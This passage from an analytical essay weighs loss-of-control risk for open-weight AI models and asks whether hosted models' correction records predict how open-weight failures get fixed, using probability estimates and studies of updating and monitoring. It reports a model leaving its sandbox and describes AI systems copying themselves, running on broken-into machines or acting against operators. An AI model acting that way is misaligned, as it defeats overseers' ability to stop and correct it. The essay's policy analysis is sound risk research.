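### The dispute over loss of control

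The last category of harm, loss of control, may not need a malicious person. It happens when an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain control. For instance, the system could copy itself to other machines or work against the person who started it.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control out of the risks their framework covers because they see "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights increases it. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. There are reasons to share their view. The most capable models are closed, so a system able to escape human control would probably appear first inside a large company, where staff might notice it and warn others. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, which limits where an escaped copy could run. And if most powerful models remain under control, people can use them to detect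 and resist those that don't.

Other people who work on AI safety think this view is too optimistic. Most research on AI control assumes that whoever runs a model wants to control it and takes basic precautions. With open weights, anyone can run a model without those precautions, and some people might deliberately free it from human control out of curiosity or on principle. When OpenAI's long-running model left its sandbox in 2026, the company was able to suspend it. If the same thing happened with downloaded weights, the user might switch off one copy, but no company could switch off the rest. The warning from a closed lab might not help much either. The lab might keep the problem secret, and even if it disclosed the problem immediately, governments would have only a few months to agree on a response before open models caught up. Later fine-tuning could also give an older published model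 abilities that it lacked when its developer tested it.

Neither side can point to an open-weight model that escaped control and that nobody could stop. But this is less reassuring than it sounds, because Tse and colleagues themselves explain that developers can't observe how people use downloaded models. Problems are much more likely to come to light inside a company with monitoring than on a private server. Kapoor and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they excluded AI takeover, which they called speculative, from their analysis.

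The two sides mainly disagree about what would happen after the first serious incident. If a runaway model depended on rented computers, cloud companies could find it and shut it down, and its open weights would matter less. If it could keep running on machines it had broken into, there might be nobody who could be asked to shut it down. The avoidance measures listed by Bernardi and colleagues include limiting an AI system's access to key resources. For a runaway copy, that would mean making it hard for software to rent computers, move money or open accounts without an identifiable person behind it. These checks would be needed before the incident, and they would apply to closed models too.

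## What a record of fixing hosted models shows about open-weight models

When a hosted model has gone wrong in public, its provider has usually corrected it within days or weeks. OpenAI took about a day to roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o, and Claude Fable 5 returned from its suspension with a new classifier. Someone might infer from such cases that people will deal with the failures of open-weight models in much the same way:

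1. Providers corrected most known failures of hosted models.
2. Open-weight models fail in similar ways.
3. Therefore people will correct most failures of open-weight models too.

The second premise is largely true. Developers train hosted and open-weight models by similar methods, and both can flatter users, invent facts or help hackers. But two models with the same fault can have very different chances of being corrected, so the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise about how corrections happen.

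### The chance of correction, step by step

For a correction to succeed, all four steps of the correction loop have to succeed. Let D mean that someone detects the failure, M that someone makes a fix, U that the fix comes into use, and E that use of the faulty version ends. The chance of a full correction is then

P(D) × P(M given D) × P(U given D and M) × P(E given D, M and U).

Suppose a company knows of 20 failures in its hosted models and has corrected 19. A simple way to estimate its chance of correcting the next one is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. After s successes in n attempts, the estimated chance of another success is

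(s + 1)/(n + 2) = 20/22, or about 91 per cent.

This estimate is lower than 19/20 because the rule starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, and 20 cases are too few to outweigh that assumption completely. On the same assumptions, there is about a 6 per cent chance that the company's true rate is below 80 per cent.

The rule works only if the next case is like the earlier ones. That is a reasonable assumption for the next failure in one of the same company's hosted models, but not for a failure in a model that people have downloaded.

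To be generous to the argument, suppose that detection and repair work exactly as well for open-weight models, and that the company's estimated 9 per cent of failures all come from those two steps. Suppose also that use moves to the repaired version at the illustrative rate from earlier, so that 67.5 per cent has moved after 180 days. Anyone who moves has both started using the fix and stopped using the faulty version, so this one figure covers the last two steps. The expected corrected share is

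20/22 × 0.675 = 0.61, or about 61 per cent.

The 91 per cent for hosted models is the chance that the company corrects a failure for everyone, while the 61 per cent for open-weight models is the average share of use that gets the correction. That share rises to about 77 per cent after 360 days but never passes 82 per cent, because a tenth of use never moves to the corrected version. The chance that a correction reaches every copy of a widely downloaded model is close to zero.

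### Carrying a result from one setting to another

Researchers have the same problem when they run a trial in one city and want to predict the result in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results they want to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects people of a given age in the same way in both cities, the researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by the number of New Yorkers of that age. In symbols,

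P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

where y is the outcome, do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment x, z is a person's age, the sum runs over all ages, and the asterisk marks New York.

The formula is wrong if the cities differ in some other way that matters. In a second example, the researchers recorded how well people speak the language, but not their age. Language skill tends to go with age but has no effect on the treatment. New Yorkers score differently from people in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if that is only because New Yorkers learn the language younger, but it needs adjusting if it is because they are older. The scores look the same in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ.

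Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw a diagram of causes and mark every process that might work differently in the two places. Leaving a process unmarked is a claim that it works the same way in both. If every process is marked, nothing learned in one place applies to the other. Bareinboim (2013) describes the task in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* as deciding whether "commonalities override differences". Pearl and Bareinboim also complain that researchers tend to list threats to generalising a result but seldom state the assumptions that would justify it, because explicit assumptions attract criticism.

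When a hosted record is used to draw conclusions about open-weight models, its correction rate can be adjusted for the kind of failure, as other rates are adjusted for age. Suppose a provider corrects 95 per cent of ordinary defects and 85 per cent of misuse problems, and that defects make up 80 per cent of its failures. Its overall rate is 93 per cent. If open-weight failures divide equally between the two kinds, reweighting lowers the rate only slightly, to 90 per cent.

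But that adjustment assumes that a given kind of failure is equally likely to be corrected in both settings. For open-weight models, the process that brings a fix into use is different, and so is the process that ends use of the old version. Both need a mark on the diagram. Estimates for those two steps have to come from open-weight models, and one can then combine them with hosted estimates for the steps that are alike. (Pearl and Bareinboim's proofs concern treatments that researchers assign. Nobody has assigned models at random to be hosted or published, so only their way of reasoning applies here.)

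### Which estimates carry over

The estimate for making a fix applies best to open-weight models, because a developer can retrain them by the same methods as hosted ones. However, many corrections to hosted models, including those to GPT-4o and Fable 5, involve no retraining. A developer can offer downloaders an earlier version or a classifier, but downloaders can ignore either. A fair estimate for open-weight models would count only the hosted failures that providers fixed by changing the weights, which are probably a minority.

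Written safety procedures have a similar limitation. Tse and colleagues adapted an existing framework for managing the risks of advanced models and found that many of its protocols assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release.

Even the willingness to make a fix depends on the setting. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how well language models find software vulnerabilities, compares several programmes that report bugs. OSS-Fuzz, Google's tester for open-source projects, and syzbot, which tests the cores of operating systems such as Linux, both find bugs automatically and report them to the people who maintain the code. Within 90 days, maintainers had fixed 71 per cent of 23,907 bugs reported by OSS-Fuzz and 26 per cent of 8,387 reported by syzbot. A prediction for syzbot based on the OSS-Fuzz record would have been almost three times the actual figure.

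Detection carries over less reliably to open-weight models. Users complained publicly about GPT-4o's flattery, and they could have done the same if they had been running the model on their own hardware. But the developer would then have had no traffic to monitor, and outside study of the weights only partly makes up for that.

The hosted record is a poor guide to the last two steps, because the provider's success depends on its power to switch off the old version. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes in which programmers moved their applications away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had announced they would retire. Of the changes involving models already shut down, an estimated 82 per cent came after the shutdown date. The median change came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

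Many of these applications had stopped working in the meantime, though sometimes nobody noticed. One that was meant to identify dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was shut down. Experience didn't seem to help. Among the 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73 per cent of the changes came after shutdown the first time, and the same share did on later occasions.

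If these had been open-weight models on the programmers' own machines, nothing would have stopped working, and many of the programmers would have had no reason to change anything. The figure needs some caution, because only 40 per cent of the late changes in a hand-checked sample were repairs to something broken, and most of the others were planned changes with no mention of breakage. People might also take a safety warning more seriously than a retirement notice.

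Longer notice reduced late changes. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89 per cent of changes came late, compared with 13 per cent after OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. But even that notice depended on a date when the service would stop, which the developer of an open-weight model can't set. The nearest comparison may be Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which Google gave an "earliest" shutdown date and later postponed the actual one. Programmers moved away from it at a nearly constant 23 to 29 changes a week, with no rush before or after any of the dates.

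Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, came closer to measuring whether people update software they run themselves. Every day for a year, they scanned the public internet for servers running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and recorded each server's version. Across five security flaws that Ollama's developers had fixed, between 0.43 and 2.90 per cent of the internet addresses that started with a vulnerable version had a repaired one by the end.

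This study covered the program that runs the models, and people may treat the weights differently. Owners who leave a server open to the internet are also probably more careless than most. A server whose address changed when its owner upgraded it would look like one server leaving and another arriving. Still, very few of these owners seem to have installed a new version of Ollama, which is easier than replacing a model that somebody has built an application on.

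A fix to a model's weights may also have to pass through other people before it reaches users. Hugging Face (2026) describes individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models, and who now influence much of what ordinary users can run. If none of them compresses the repaired model, people without expensive hardware may be unable to use it.

### The same reasoning for three kinds of failure

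The worked example fits an ordinary defect, such as a model that gets sums wrong, reasonably well because users want the repair. The 61 per cent figure could be too low if the repaired model is also better in other ways, or too high if most people use derivatives that nobody has repaired.

People who deliberately misuse a model don't want the repair. If only 5 per cent of malicious use moves to the repaired version, the corrected share is 20/22 × 0.05, or about 5 per cent, and finding and repairing more faults could not raise it above 5 per cent. Records of fixing hosted models are particularly misleading about deliberate misuse, because providers often correct it by banning accounts or blocking requests, which doesn't require the user's agreement.

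When a model acts against its operators' intentions, detection is the step most likely to fail, especially on private machines. If detection and repair together succeed only half the time for a downloaded model, and 67.5 per cent of use moves to the repaired version, then about 34 per cent of use is corrected. This estimate may be too low, because every copy of the original has the same weights, so one careful operator who notices the behaviour can warn everyone else.

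| Kind of failure | Chance that someone detects and repairs it | Share of relevant use that has moved after 180 days | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defect | 91% | 67.5% | 61% |
| Deliberate misuse | 91% | 5% | 5% |
| Acting against operators' intentions | 50% | 67.5% | 34% |

All the inputs in the table are invented. The differences between the rows matter more than the figures because they show that a single failure rate would hide the kind of failure people are least likely to correct.

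### What developers cannot see

It is hard to replace these estimates with measurements of the harm open-weight models have actually done, because developers can't see how people use the weights they download. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collected the problems that specialists described in three workshops and 87 papers. One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Another said that efforts to track AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage.

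These are opinions rather than measurements, but they suggest that any count of incidents is biased. Suppose that hosted and open-weight models each contribute to 200 harmful incidents a year, and that 40 per cent of the hosted incidents come to light but only 2 per cent of the open-weight ones. The public record would contain 80 hosted incidents and 4 open-weight ones. Someone who relied on these counts would conclude that hosted models were 20 times as dangerous, when the two were equally dangerous.

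Incident counts are unreliable even for hosted models. Rao and colleagues report that companies have little incentive to disclose incidents and that each public database uses its own inclusion criteria. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images is well documented, but that systematic data on the frequency and severity of these harms remain limited.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of open-weight models use indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models. Developers could learn from these patterns what kinds of misuse to expect, but probably not how much. People whom a host would ban have a particular reason to use a downloaded model, so the hosted data would miss their behaviour.

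Despite this loss of visibility, open weights let outsiders inspect the model itself. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a researcher with the weights can keep testing one fixed version. A company can change a hosted model between experiments, which may make it impossible to tell whether a reported flaw has disappeared or never existed. Outsiders can also check a claimed repair to an open-weight model by comparing the old and new versions for as long as they like.

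Researchers often use this access, but mostly with small models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* reports that 53.6 per cent of the studies it examined from the period since language models became common used at least one open-weight model. The median model had 8 billion weights. The largest models can do the most damage, but they need expensive hardware and so probably get less scrutiny per user.

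Researchers also learn different things from inspecting a model than from monitoring its use. By studying the weights, they can discover that a model will explain how to break into a bank's computers, but not whether anyone has asked it to. Open weights therefore make it easier to learn what a model can do and harder to learn what people do with it. Knowing what a model can do helps someone repair it, but they also need to know how people use it to tell whether the repair made any difference.

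### Years without a known catastrophe

Meta's first LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, so capable open-weight language models have circulated for almost four years. Nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to one of them. This is real evidence, but its strength depends on the level of risk in question.

If the risk of a catastrophe had been 50 per cent a year, the chance of four years without one would have been only 6 per cent, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. The chance would have been 66 per cent if the risk had been 10 per cent a year, and 96 per cent if it had been 1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these last two risks equally plausible should now put about 59 per cent on the lower one, which is only a small change from 50 per cent even though the risks differ tenfold.

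The calculation also treats the models of 2023 and 2026 as equally dangerous. GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to come close to Claude Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome, has been public only since 25 August 2026. Even if models of that strength carried a 10 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe, there would be about a 97 per cent chance of no catastrophe in their first hundred days. The years without a catastrophe are much better evidence about older, weaker models. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that that year's open models would soon cause a disaster has good reason to be less confident now.

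People would notice a catastrophe, but investigators might not discover that an open-weight model had contributed to it. If four serious attacks had involved such models, and investigators had a one-in-ten chance of tracing each one to the model, the chance that they traced none would be 66 per cent.

The absence of disasters is weak evidence that anyone is correcting the models. A flaw can stay in millions of copies without causing a catastrophe because it is minor, because other defences work, or because nobody capable of exploiting it has tried. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice for governments an "evidence dilemma", since acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. For open weights, waiting has another drawback, because more copies will be in circulation by the time the data are available.

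### Reasons the comparison may be too harsh

Most users of open-weight models may never handle the weights. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that what happens after a release depends both on whether the model is publicly available and on who has the resources and skills to use it. In *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, an analyst at Constellation Research hypothesizes that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they start running them on their own machines, because they can leave the hardware to a host.

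If that is right, the hosted record becomes more relevant. Suppose hosts carry 80 per cent of a model's use and all install a repair, while 67.5 per cent of the remaining use moves to the repaired version within 180 days. Then 93.5 per cent of all use has moved, and the corrected share rises from 61 to 85 per cent. For ordinary defects, that is close to the hosted figure of 91 per cent. Repairs by hosts make much less difference to misuse, because people who want to hide what they are doing have a reason to avoid hosts.

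A warning might reach even people who run models on rented machines. In the Ollama study, ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for almost 47 per cent of the exposed servers, weighted by how long each was visible. Xu, Li and colleagues suggest that these companies could alert their customers and change unsafe default settings. However, the companies could not easily tell which models were running on servers that weren't exposed.

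Another reason for optimism is that new models replace old ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that when a new version appears, the market shares of competing versions move halfway to their new levels in about five and a half weeks. If open-weight users moved that fast, and a tenth still never moved, about 86 per cent of use would have moved after 180 days, and the corrected share would be 79 per cent. But the old version may keep some of its share, and the estimate does not separate people replacing a faulty model from people who want a better or cheaper one.

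The Ollama study shows how replacing old servers with new ones can reduce vulnerability even when hardly anyone updates. In seven months, the share of servers vulnerable to one flaw fell from 55 to 24 per cent, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. But the share vulnerable to a much older flaw rose from 7.9 to 9.3 per cent. The most common version over the whole year was a 2024 release that still had the older flaw, so people setting up new servers don't always choose the latest software.

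Programmers also tend to keep the models they have. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. Projects changed which models they used in only 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed their ordinary software libraries. Most of these changes added a model and kept the existing ones. A new model can therefore become popular while existing software still uses an old one.

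*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions of open-weight models in use at the same time on hosting services. It suggests that customers may stay with an older version because they have already tested it and tuned their software for it. It also warns that data from a single point in time can't prove this, because some customers may have been partway through switching to the new version.

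Finally, the hosted record may overstate how often companies correct failures, because it leaves out failures that nobody detected and because companies often decide for themselves which failures to publish and whether a correction worked. If there were 10 undetected failures besides the 20 known ones, the company would have corrected 19 of 30, and the rule of succession would give 62.5 per cent instead of 91.

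This weakens the case for hosting, but it strengthens the case for open weights only if outside inspection finds many of the hidden failures. With 67.5 per cent of use moving in 180 days, people would have to detect and repair about 93 per cent of failures in open-weight models to match the hosted company's 62.5 per cent. Openness could conceivably make that possible for faults that show up when researchers test a model, but this is much less likely for faults that appear only in private use.

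### Observations that would test the inference

Researchers could replace most of the invented numbers with measurements. The table lists results that would make the hosted record a better or worse guide to open-weight models. The thresholds are suggestions, and it would be best to set them before collecting any data.

| What to measure | Result that would support the inference | Result that would count against it |
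|---|---|---|
| Time for half of a model's use to update after a warning | Under six weeks, including use outside hosts | Over six months, or a long halt before half has moved |
| Derivatives repaired after 180 days | Most of those still in use | Only a few, or only those with active maintainers |
| Copies surviving a withdrawal | Few that are easy to find, with little use | Popular copies back within days |
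| Harm traced to superseded versions | No more than those versions' share of use | Much more than their share of use |

To measure updating, researchers would need to follow the same users over time, because totals like those in the Ollama study can improve even when hardly anyone updates. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* likewise calls for data that track groups of users from a release date. Hosts could publish the share of requests that go to each version, and programs such as Ollama could ask users for permission to report which model file they run. No single source would be enough, so researchers would need to combine several, as *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) does when it uses downloads, numbers of derivatives and shares of the market for running models to estimate how widely people have adopted open models.

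The fairest comparison would involve one open-weight model with one flaw and one repair. Researchers could measure how quickly use shifted to the repaired version at hosts and on private machines. Since the model, the flaw and the repair would be the same in both places, most of the difference in speed would come from who controls the copies and what sort of people use them.

Researchers could list a model's known derivatives on the day of a warning, test a random sample for the flaw, and retest that sample 180 days later. Sampling is necessary because Hugging Face has counted more than 151,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, according to Constellation Research. Researchers would also have to look beyond model-sharing sites. Nguyen and colleagues found references to one flagged model in 449 GitHub repositories, five of which distributed ready-made packages containing the model. Such a package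 keeps the old weights until someone rebuilds it, even if the model's page has long offered a repair.

Researchers studying withdrawals could compute a digital fingerprint of the withdrawn file and search the main sites for it after a day, a week and a year. This would find exact copies but miss compressed or fine-tuned ones. To find those, they would have to compare the weights. They should record both how many copies there are and how much people use each one.

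Tracing harm to superseded versions would be the most direct test and the hardest to carry out. Investigators who find a model on a suspect's computer could record its exact version and whether a repair was available at the time of the crime. If superseded versions accounted for 10 per cent of a model's use but 60 per cent of the harm traced to it, updates would have reached mostly harmless users, and a high corrected share would overstate how much the repair had reduced harm. Investigators would also need to check whether suspects had chosen the old version because of its flaw. Better warnings might help if suspects had never heard of the update, but people who had deliberately kept the old version would ignore them.
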